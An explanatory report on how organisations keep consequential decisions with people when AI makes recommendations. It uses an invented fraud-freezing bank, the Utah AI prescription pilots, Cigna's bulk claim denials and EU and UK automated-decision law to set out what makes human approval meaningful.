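# Human decision rights over consequential AI recommendations

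## What it means to reserve a decision for a person

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose what to do in individual cases, such as whether to freeze an account, admit a patient or interview an applicant. Many reserve the decision for a person. The AI's proposal is then a recommendation, meaning that it has no effect until someone adopts it. The person holds the decision right, which is the recognised authority to settle that kind of question for the organisation. This division matters most for consequential decisions, where errors are severe, hard to reverse or damaging to someone's rights or livelihood.

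A policy can assign a decision right in one line, but a person who approves whatever appears on the screen isn't exercising that right. Four requirements aim to prevent this: a named person approves, that person records their own judgment first, every recommendation comes with the strongest case against it, and people regularly do the work without the AI.

### An invented bank

In an invented example, a bank's AI makes 1,000 recommendations a month to freeze a customer's account for suspected fraud. It is right in 900 cases, but in the other 100 the customer has done nothing wrong. A wrong freeze can leave someone unable to pay rent, while a missed fraud costs money.

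A fraud officer rules on each recommendation. Her month could go in several ways:

| What the officer does | Correct freezes | Wrong freezes | Frauds let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Rejects 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones | 855 | 40 | 45 |

In the last row, the officer decides correctly in 915 cases, only 15 more than if she had accepted every recommendation. Her overrides let 60 innocent customers keep access to their money, but also let 45 frauds through. The AI's accuracy does not settle whether that is a good exchange, which depends on how the bank weighs customers being unable to pay rent against losses from fraud.

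### Recommending, deciding, carrying out and checking

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each class to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the bank, software automatically collects the transaction records and scores them. It then proposes an action, but the officer chooses. Once she confirms, software locks the account. The bank has kept the decision for a person even though the other three classes run automatically.

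Checking is another job, and it covers the whole arrangement as well as single cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work, assess its risks, decide whether to intervene, and do so if needed. Its example is a hospital where a radiologist reads head scans with an AI's help and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The bank's equivalent would be a manager who reviews last month's freezes and notices that recent immigrants account for half of the wrong ones. The officer could easily miss that pattern because he or she sees one file at a time.

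Gaube and colleagues allow for one person to do both jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, see a conflict in this, because someone who must act for the process to run is part of it and may lack the distance to judge it. If an organisation cannot avoid the overlap, they suggest placing an independent overseer at a higher level.

An AI that only makes recommendations can still determine a lot. The bank's system selects which accounts reach the officer, so she never rules on a fraud that it failed to flag. Its proposal may also become the decision in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 Durham Constabulary introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers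 kept the final say but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it operated autonomously wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations, regardless of the legal tests for human involvement. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, though, because an officer at the invented bank who made no mistakes would still agree with the AI 900 times in 1,000.

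### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three phrases describe a person's role in overseeing an AI system. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines human in the loop as human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, which it says is often neither possible nor desirable. Human on the loop means people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. Human in command means people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

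Baum and Laux distinguish the first two more sharply, by cause and effect. With a person in the loop, the process produces no decision until that person contributes, while with a person on the loop, it runs by default and the person can stop or change it. The difference matters when the person does nothing. Suppose the bank's officer falls behind. If each freeze waits for her approval, the accounts she has not reached stay open. If each freeze takes effect after thirty minutes unless she objects, those accounts lock, including the ones that belong to innocent customers with rent due. Her screen and her training could be identical under both designs. The two designs are levels five and six on the influential scale of automation levels that Parasuraman and colleagues set out, and Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a difference in kind as one more increment.

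People in command govern how the system is used rather than decide individual cases. The bank's directors are in command when they rule that the AI may recommend freezes but never impose them, or that it may not be used on accounts that receive welfare payments, and when they retain the power to withdraw it. Baum and Laux treat such rule-setting as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, if people revisit the rules in response to how the system behaves. The Commission's separate term is more useful here because the people who set the rules seldom decide the cases.

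The term "human in the loop" has no settled meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three lineages: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's feedback helps to train the model. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, which asks only for human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. That criticism is fair, but it applies less to an approval gate, which anyone can test by withholding approval and seeing whether the action goes ahead. In this report, "human in the loop" therefore means that an action does not go ahead until a person approves it.

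Whether the bank needs a gate is debatable. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the form of oversight to the level of risk. They place financial fraud detection on the loop, where people monitor the system and intervene periodically, which can limit the risk without slowing operations. That suits detection, which harms nobody until someone acts on it, but freezing an account is such an action and can cause a person to lose their home.

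According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high; monitoring is more efficient but depends on vigilance, which decays. The invented bank is already close to that volume. Its 1,000 recommendations a month come to about 48 a day over 21 working days, and reviewing them at ten minutes each fills an eight-hour shift. AI agents make the problem worse because they carry out long chains of actions on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every step such agents take, and proposes placing human decisions at defined points according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

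Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee that they think about the decision. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without genuine judgment, satisfies the causal definition but doesn't oversee anything.

### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, as when the officer follows a recommendation to freeze the account of a customer who was only paying a deposit on a flat. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when she dismisses a warning and a thief empties the account. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. An officer may distrust the system and still accept its advice because she has forty more files to review.

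The two errors should be measured separately. In the table's last row, the officer overrelies in 40 of the 100 cases where the AI is wrong (40%) and underrelies in 45 of the 900 where it is right (5%). Neither rate can be seen in her overall agreement rate of 89.5%. A colleague who rejected 105 recommendations at random would agree with the AI just as often but catch only about ten of the wrong ones, while she catches 60. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same objection to agreement as a measure. Appropriate reliance, as they use the term, requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

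Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, an officer reviewing a suspicious payment might see that it went to the customer's landlord, as it does every month, but discount that fact because the screen shows a fraud warning. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, as is haste. The EU's AI Act names the bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on ...". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Experiments can measure how often the bias leads people to approve recommendations they should reject.

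Calibration is how closely people's confidence, in themselves or in the AI, matches how often that confidence proves right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the standard illustration: someone who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments should be correct in about 70% of them. An AI can also be calibrated, but that doesn't always help the person deciding. If the bank's AI gave each of its 1,000 recommendations a 90% probability of fraud, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help the officer find the 100 innocent customers.

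The officer's own calibration matters because, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) observes, deciding when to defer to a model and when to override it is itself a probability judgment. (An override is any decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.) The paper's experiment shows that a well-calibrated model does not necessarily make its users well calibrated. First, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to certainty, and a third saw only its classifications. When the novices later worked alone, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its average calibration error, where zero is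 perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by similar small amounts in all three groups. The result may not carry over to experienced fraud officers, since the participants were beginners at a single visual task, but it is evidence against assuming that an accurate confidence score is enough.

### The four requirements

The first requirement is a named approver, an identified individual who must accept or reject each recommendation and answer for the result. Without one, the officer can blame the AI for a freeze, the technical team can blame the officer, and the customer has no one to argue with. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes something similar for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Before anyone acted on a decision to release or scale up a system, the company would record who made the decision, who challenged it, and who overrode any warning.

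The second requirement is that the person record a first judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. This guards against anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to shift towards one they have already seen. At the bank, the officer would enter "freeze" or "leave open" before the AI's view appeared. Her queue would also include unflagged accounts, so that an account's presence there would not reveal the AI's view. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means any design that makes people think about a case themselves before they can accept advice. Baum and Laux give a reason for requiring this. Two people in the same position in a process can differ in whether they form their judgment independently of the system or through it, and a judgment formed through the system is a poor check on it.

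The third, the counter-argument requirement, is that every recommendation must come with the strongest case against it. This is meant to prevent one-sided advice. For example, three large transfers to a new payee look like fraud until the officer also reads that the payee is a letting agent and that the customer reported a change of address last week.

The fourth is unaided work, cases that people handle without AI help to keep their skill or to measure it. It guards against deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that some deskilling does little harm: people who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, but calculators are highly reliable. Deskilling matters more with an AI that gets one in ten recommendations wrong, because somebody still has to recognise the errors.

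These four requirements have separate origins. Naming someone who answers for a decision comes from law and management. Recording a judgment first and arguing the opposite case come mostly from research on how people make decisions, and practicing without the machine comes mostly from aviation. No single standard appears to impose all four. Mitchell and colleagues come fairly close in their inventory of ways to support human overseers, which includes recording one's own view before seeing an AI agent's and regularly working without AI. The inventory does not require the strongest counter-argument to accompany each recommendation. Its nearest item is a prompt at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", which leaves the reviewer to find the counter-argument alone.

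## Which decisions are reserved, and for whom

All four requirements take people's time, so no organisation can apply them to everything its AI systems produce. Five tests help it choose which decisions to reserve: how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether it affects someone's rights, how many cases the same error would reach, and how far the case differs from those the AI has handled before.

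### Applying the tests

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. The invented bank can unlock an account in seconds, but a customer who missed the rent in the meantime may already have an eviction notice. Reversibility should therefore be judged by the effect on the person, not on the database. LogRocket, a software company that publishes advice for product managers, also asks how easily someone would detect the error. Detection affects reversibility because nobody corrects a mistake they haven't noticed. A customer who can't use her card phones the bank the same day, while a job applicant may never find out that an AI screened him out.

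Effects on rights can justify reserving a decision even when little money is at stake, as when an agency refuses someone a small welfare payment. Scale matters because a model that misreads one kind of payment does so for every customer, while a fraud officer who makes the same mistake gets only her own files wrong. Novelty matters because a track record covers only the cases that produced it. If a new payment app launched last month, the AI's 90% accuracy last year is weak evidence of how well it will judge payments made through the app.

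The five tests should not be added up into a score, because an error that is both severe and irreversible is reason enough to require approval, even in a familiar type of case that arises twice a year. Scale and novelty on their own may call only for closer monitoring. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of a clinical trial AI that processes most reports of non-serious side effects alone and passes a report to a person if, for instance, it might be serious. This saves a lot of reviewing, but if the AI mistakes a serious report for a routine one, no person sees it.

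### Rankings and small steps

Ranking people is a consequential decision when a person's place in the list determines whether anyone looks at their case. Suppose an AI ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. She chooses freely among those 20, but the AI has in effect rejected the other 380 before she makes the official decision.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) recounts the real case of Togo's Novissi programme, which ranked households by their mobile phone data to send aid to the poorest 29%. In rural areas it missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach. The government's options for choosing by area would have missed 55% to 67%. A formula based on household characteristics would have missed about 37%, but it needed a national registry that Togo lacked. Using the ranking may well have been right, but having people approve each payment could not have helped the families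 it left out. To reserve a decision like this for people, an organisation has to give them control of the ranking criteria and the cut-off, and have someone read a random sample of the excluded cases.

Small decisions that add up are harder to spot. Suppose the bank's AI also cuts overdraft limits by £50 at a time. Nobody would reserve a £50 change. But a customer whose limit falls every month loses £600 of credit in a year, and if the AI cuts 4,000 limits in one month, the bank has withdrawn £200,000 of credit without anyone deciding to. The bank could instead reserve the total, so that a person approves the policy and a ceiling, such as £150 per customer per year, and the AI needs fresh approval to exceed it. Companies have long had the same problem with purchasing, where staff split a large order into several small ones to stay below the amount that requires a signature.

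### What AI companies require

Organisations that use a commercial model are not entirely free to choose which decisions to reserve for humans. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, housing, medicine, law enforcement, and financial activities and credit. Anthropic's September 2025 policy covers similar fields and requires a qualified professional to review Claude's output "prior to dissemination or finalization" when that output gives advice or feeds into decisions that directly affect individuals.

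Anthropic's wording is more demanding because it specifies both the reviewer's competence and the timing of the review. A bank that froze accounts for suspected fraud and had a person check them later could argue that it met OpenAI's rule, but would struggle to argue that it met Anthropic's. It is unclear whether Anthropic's rule covers fraud freezes, since its examples of financial decisions are investment advice, loan approvals and creditworthiness. Neither company requires its customers to name the reviewer.

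### Who proposes, approves, acts and checks

After an organisation reserves a decision, it must still settle who does what. In the classic economic analysis, *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) set out to explain how organisations survive when the people making important decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences. A chief executive who makes a bad acquisition, for example, mostly loses the shareholders' money.

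Their explanation divides a decision into four steps:

- **Initiation:** someone proposes what to do.
- **Ratification:** someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
- **Implementation:** someone carries them out.
- **Monitoring:** someone measures how well the decision makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen use "decision management" for initiating and implementing decisions, which the same people usually do, and "decision control" for ratifying and monitoring them. They hypothesise that organisations whose managers don't bear the main financial risk survive partly by separating the two, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision.

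At the hypothetical bank, the AI initiates a freeze, the officer ratifies it, software implements it, and a manager monitors the results. Under this theory, software may both propose the freeze and lock the account, but it should not approve its own proposals, and the manager should not judge it only by accuracy figures the software produced.

Fama and Jensen also argue that large organisations should delegate control to the people who have knowledge that is hard to pass on. The approver should therefore be someone who can read a transaction history, which probably rules out the bank's directors.

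But the theory doesn't cover consequential decisions that mostly harm people other than the owners. Fama and Jensen expect small firms to combine management and control when the decision makers are also the owners, because owners lose their own money when they make mistakes. If a landlord lets an AI pick tenants, most of the harm from a wrong rejection falls on the applicant, so the landlord's ownership is no reason to skip the check.

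Many workplaces already assign roles with schemes such as RAPID or RACI. RAPID, from the consultancy Bain & Company, stands for recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. "Agree" belongs to people who must sign off on a recommendation before it goes forward, such as lawyers. In RACI, the responsible person does the work, the accountable person answers for it, and others are consulted or informed. The bank's process fits them as follows:

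| Step | At the bank | RAPID | RACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The AI proposes a freeze | Recommend | Responsible |
| Ratification | The officer accepts or rejects it | Decide | Accountable |
| Implementation | Software locks the account | Perform | Responsible |
| Monitoring | A manager reviews past freezes | No role | No role |

Neither scheme has a role for monitoring, so the bank could assign every role and still have nobody checking last month's freezes. AI also fits awkwardly into such schemes because, as LogRocket points out, they treat every participant as a person who can explain their contribution and answer a challenge. LogRocket advises treating AI as a tool that a named person uses. At the bank, the head of the team that runs the model could hold the "recommend" role and be accountable for the model's recommendations.

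*Decision Rights*, a working draft on AI governance, warns that the people who understand a model often make the real decisions, regardless of whom the RACI chart names. It suggests asking an organisation who made its last three decisions about deploying AI, and on what basis. The same question also works for individual recommendations.

### Why one person, and when two

The UK's Senior Managers Regime shows why regulators make named individuals responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

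In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new IT platform in 2018. Abarca had not made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. Someone who approves an AI's recommendation similarly relies on work that they didn't do and may not fully understand.

A committee can still discuss a hard case, as long as one member makes the decision and answers for it. However, the Senior Managers Regime names people who run parts of a business, not people who rule on single cases. The invented bank needs to name both. Its officer should answer for her rulings, and the executive in charge of financial crime should answer for whether she has the time, training and authority to make them. If the bank named only the officer, it could blame her for a queue that nobody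 could have reviewed properly. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning from medicine that clinicians and patients can end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an opaque AI's failures.

Some decisions warrant two approvers, particularly irreversible ones where one careless or dishonest person could do great harm, such as releasing a very large payment. But a second approver can also block more correct recommendations, as the bank's figures illustrate. On her own, the officer approves 40 of the 100 wrong freezes and blocks 45 of the 900 right ones. Suppose a second officer, equally good, must also approve each freeze, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Wrong freezes fall from 40 to 16, but escaped frauds rise from 45 to about 88, and reviewing time nearly doubles. If the second officer can see the first one's approval, their mistakes will probably be related, and the bank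 will gain less.

The effect reverses if the second person reviews only what the first rejected and can reinstate it. Missed frauds then fall to about two, but wrong freezes rise to 64. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has used second reviewers in roughly this way. In its first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. This figure could not have been lower than 91%, because no second physician reviewed the approvals.

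### Rights that run in one direction

An organisation can also let an AI take some actions alone but reserve rejections for a person. Nowak's AllotNet, a model meant to help aid agencies decide whom to help first, is designed to work this way. It may line up cases for a person to review, but only a person may turn someone down, because a mistaken rejection deprives the applicant of aid. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an artificial population, so the rule hasn't yet been tried on real applicants.

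The rule has a weakness when money is short. If an agency can afford to help 1,000 households and works down the queue from the top, the household ranked 5,000th gets nothing, even though neither the AI nor a person rejected it. Nowak's design partly addresses this by having people set the weights that determine the order. People can also read those weights and ask why a household ranks where it does.

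The direction in which the AI may act alone should depend on which mistake does more harm. At the invented bank, the AI might be free to lift a freeze when new evidence clears the customer, but not to impose one. In a hospital, it might be free to move a patient up the queue for a doctor, but not to send anyone home. A bank that mostly feared fraud losses might instead let the AI impose freezes but not lift them, which would leave customers to bear the harm from mistakes.

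### Rights that loosen with evidence

A decision right can also pass from a person to an AI in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a year-long pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives much the same outline.

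The company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), differs in important ways. In it, two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving an escalation or a side effect. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

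The most important change is from the first stage to the second, when the decision right passes from physicians to the system. In the first stage, a physician must approve every prescription before it reaches a patient. From the second stage on, a physician can only correct a prescription that the patient already has.

The evidence for taking that step is weak. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 such patients, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Meeting the agreement target is also weak evidence, because a physician who approved every recommendation would meet it. Having two physicians review each case independently would make the agreement rate more informative, because how often they disagreed with each other would show how much disagreement to expect with the AI.

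Sampling also misses errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, but about a third of the time it would contain none.

These odds would be poor for chemotherapy but are easier to accept for acne, because Utah and the company have kept the scope narrow. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the system serves only adults, excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and can choose only from treatment pathways that people approved in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from disclaiming legal liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause. This clause makes the company answerable once physicians stop approving each prescription, but it doesn't name a responsible individual. Sara Gerke, a law professor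 at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

Doctronic's pilot also has stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Five months in, Fierce Healthcare found physicians still in the loop, which suggests that such stages can last a while. The AI's authority can also be narrowed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists changes that include removing one drug from those the AI may renew.

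### How much a bank can reserve

An organisation can reserve only as many decisions as its people have time to make. Reviewing the invented bank's 1,000 monthly recommendations takes about 33 hours at two minutes a case, or 250 hours at 15 minutes a case. An officer who works 21 eight-hour days a month has 168 hours, before subtracting holidays and meetings.

One officer can easily glance at every case, but she can examine only 672 of them for 15 minutes each, which leaves 328 waiting each month. After three months the backlog is 984 open accounts, almost a full month's worth, and about nine in ten of them involve real fraud. Her manager will want her to speed up, and the easiest way is to think less about each case.

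The other requirements add review time. If the bank mixes 200 unflagged accounts into the queue so that the officer can't guess the AI's view, the 15-minute reviews take 300 hours in total. If every freeze needs two approvers, the total is up to 500 hours without those extra accounts, which is the work of about three full-time officers.

The bank could hire them. It could also vary the time per case, since one officer has enough hours for about 620 full reviews and 380 two-minute ones. But someone has to choose which customers get the two-minute reviews, and if the AI chooses, the bank has another ranking that determines outcomes early.

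A third option is to reserve fewer decisions by making some of the actions milder. In 400 of the 1,000 cases, say, the AI might hold the suspicious payment for an hour while the bank texts the customer, and leave the rest of the account alone. A short hold does much less damage than a freeze and is easy to undo, so it could go ahead without approval. Reviewing the remaining 600 freezes would take 150 hours at 15 minutes each, which one officer could manage. The bank would still need to limit how many holds the AI can place on the same customer.

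## When a human approval counts as meaningful

An approval is meaningful only if the person who gives it could realistically have refused. That person needs the competence to judge the case, the authority to refuse, enough time, information that doesn't come only from the AI, and no penalty for disagreeing with it. Without these conditions, the invented bank could hire enough fraud officers to open every file and still get meaningless approvals.

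### Five conditions

Each condition can fail while the other four hold, so an organisation has to check them separately.

To be competent, an approver needs to know both the subject and the AI system's weak points. Suppose a hospital asks its bed manager to approve an AI's recommendations to send patients home. She can refuse any of them, has an hour to review each, can read the full notes and won't get into trouble for saying no. But she isn't a clinician, and she can't tell that one patient's blood results make going home dangerous. A senior doctor could lack the second kind of knowledge if nobody had told him that the AI's developers left dialysis patients out of its training data.

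Capable staff can lack authority even when they deal directly with the people affected. In *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, Guillaud (2026) retells an experience of the researcher Antonio Aloisi, whose airline had used an algorithm to sell more tickets than the plane had seats. Staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the waiting list, regardless of circumstances. They could have listened to a passenger on the way to a funeral, but the procedure left them almost nothing to decide. The EDPS describes a larger case from 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

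A lack of time is harder to notice. On a busy day the bank's officer has 96 files instead of 48, which gives her five minutes for each. One customer's change of address, which would explain three suspicious transfers, is recorded in a separate system that takes eight minutes to search. She knows where to look and is free to reject the freeze, but she approves it because the next file is waiting. An organisation can check for this problem by comparing how long approvers spend on a case with how long it takes just to read the documents.

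The information condition is the easiest to overlook, because a screen full of data looks like evidence. For example, an AI in a warehouse might recommend dismissing a packer for low productivity. The manager studies the packer's hourly rate and idle time, charted over three months. All of this data comes from a handheld scanner that has been failing to record half her parcels, so nothing on the screen could reveal the mistake. Asking the packer would help, but asking the AI to explain its recommendation wouldn't, since the explanation would rest on the same scans.

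The EDPS notes that operators may also avoid overriding a system because they fear what will happen if its recommendation later proves correct. Incentives can create this fear unintentionally. Suppose the bank bases bonuses on missed frauds, which show up as losses, and doesn't track wrong freezes. A colleague who accepts every recommendation lets no frauds through, so he gets the bonus ahead of the officer, even though her overrides spare 60 innocent customers. She will probably start accepting more recommendations. To prevent this, the bank would have to examine a sample of acceptances as strictly as it examines overrides. It could still discipline an officer who rejected recommendations carelessly.

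### Cigna's bulk denials

Several of these conditions failed at once at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary, but in March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files.

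Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the code for each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the codes didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. According to their investigation, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with about 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim.

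One patient, Nick van Terheyden, was himself a doctor. Cigna refused to pay about $350 for a blood test his physician had ordered to check for vitamin D deficiency. The denial letter said a medical director had found the test medically unnecessary, although it had revealed a deficiency. Van Terheyden appealed and eventually won. Most patients never appeal, and internal documents showed that Cigna expected only about 5% to do so.

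Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, matches codes without using AI, and never denies anyone care because the review happens after treatment. The last point is accurate, but a denial still leaves the patient with the bill. And a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds isn't reviewing them, whether or not the software counts as AI.

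Cigna could better defend itself by arguing that people made the real decision earlier, when they wrote the list of codes. That may be reasonable for a simple coverage rule. But the doctors' signatures would then be pointless, and the argument doesn't suit a judgment of medical necessity, which depends on the patient. The doctors were qualified to make that judgment, but they didn't have enough time or the patient's records.

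California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers this kind of review. It bars health insurers from letting AI "or other software" deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law also applies to reviews after treatment. It sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer cannot consider a patient's medical history, as the law requires, in 1.2 seconds.

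The state has since passed a looser rule for employers. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that from 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output before anyone acts on it. The article objects that the reviewer may just check the machine's work against the machine's own numbers, as the imaginary warehouse manager did. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether "corroborate" comes to mean finding other evidence or only looking at the same evidence again.

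### EU law on solely automated decisions

European law restricts decisions that people don't really make. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

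The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this article in 2026. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

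Those decisions are a fairly simple case because no person took part in them, but nominal approval is harder. If it were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, any company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision without reviewing it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the idea that nominal approval is enough in April 2023, in an earlier dispute over Uber drivers, when it found that human involvement in several dismissals was little more than symbolic.

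The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A bank had refused a consumer a loan because of a low SCHUFA score, and the consumer asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score. The dispute was over whether SCHUFA had made a "decision", since it only supplied a number and the bank chose what to do with it.

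The court observed that, in practice, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would have no protection at the stage that settled the outcome. The court therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract.

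Having a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily protect the company that supplied the recommendation. But the court didn't say how much a decision must rely on a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Agreement rates can't be used to set that threshold, since even a perfect officer would usually agree with the bank's AI. A regulator would learn more by asking what the officer does when the file contradicts the recommendation.

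### The UK's new test

Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that four new articles, 22A to 22D, replaced Article 22 of the UK's post-Brexit version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as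 meaningful involvement.

If the invented bank were in the UK, it could thus lawfully either involve an officer meaningfully in every freeze or let the AI impose freezes and give customers the safeguards afterwards. The second option is cheaper, but it leaves the customer to challenge the freeze, perhaps after already missing the rent.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, is consulting on how to apply the test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), still a draft in March 2026, lists freezing a bank account over suspected fraud among decisions that can be significant. For a person's involvement to be meaningful, it has five criteria. The person should:

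- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. By this standard, the physicians' review in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot would not count as meaningful involvement, because patients already have their prescriptions by then. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

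In a less demanding example from the ICO, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this review as meaningful, but the clocking-in data won't show whether the clock is wrong or the employee had permission to start late. The ICO's older guidance on AI was stricter. Reviewers were expected to weigh the recommendation, consider all the available data and take additional factors into account.

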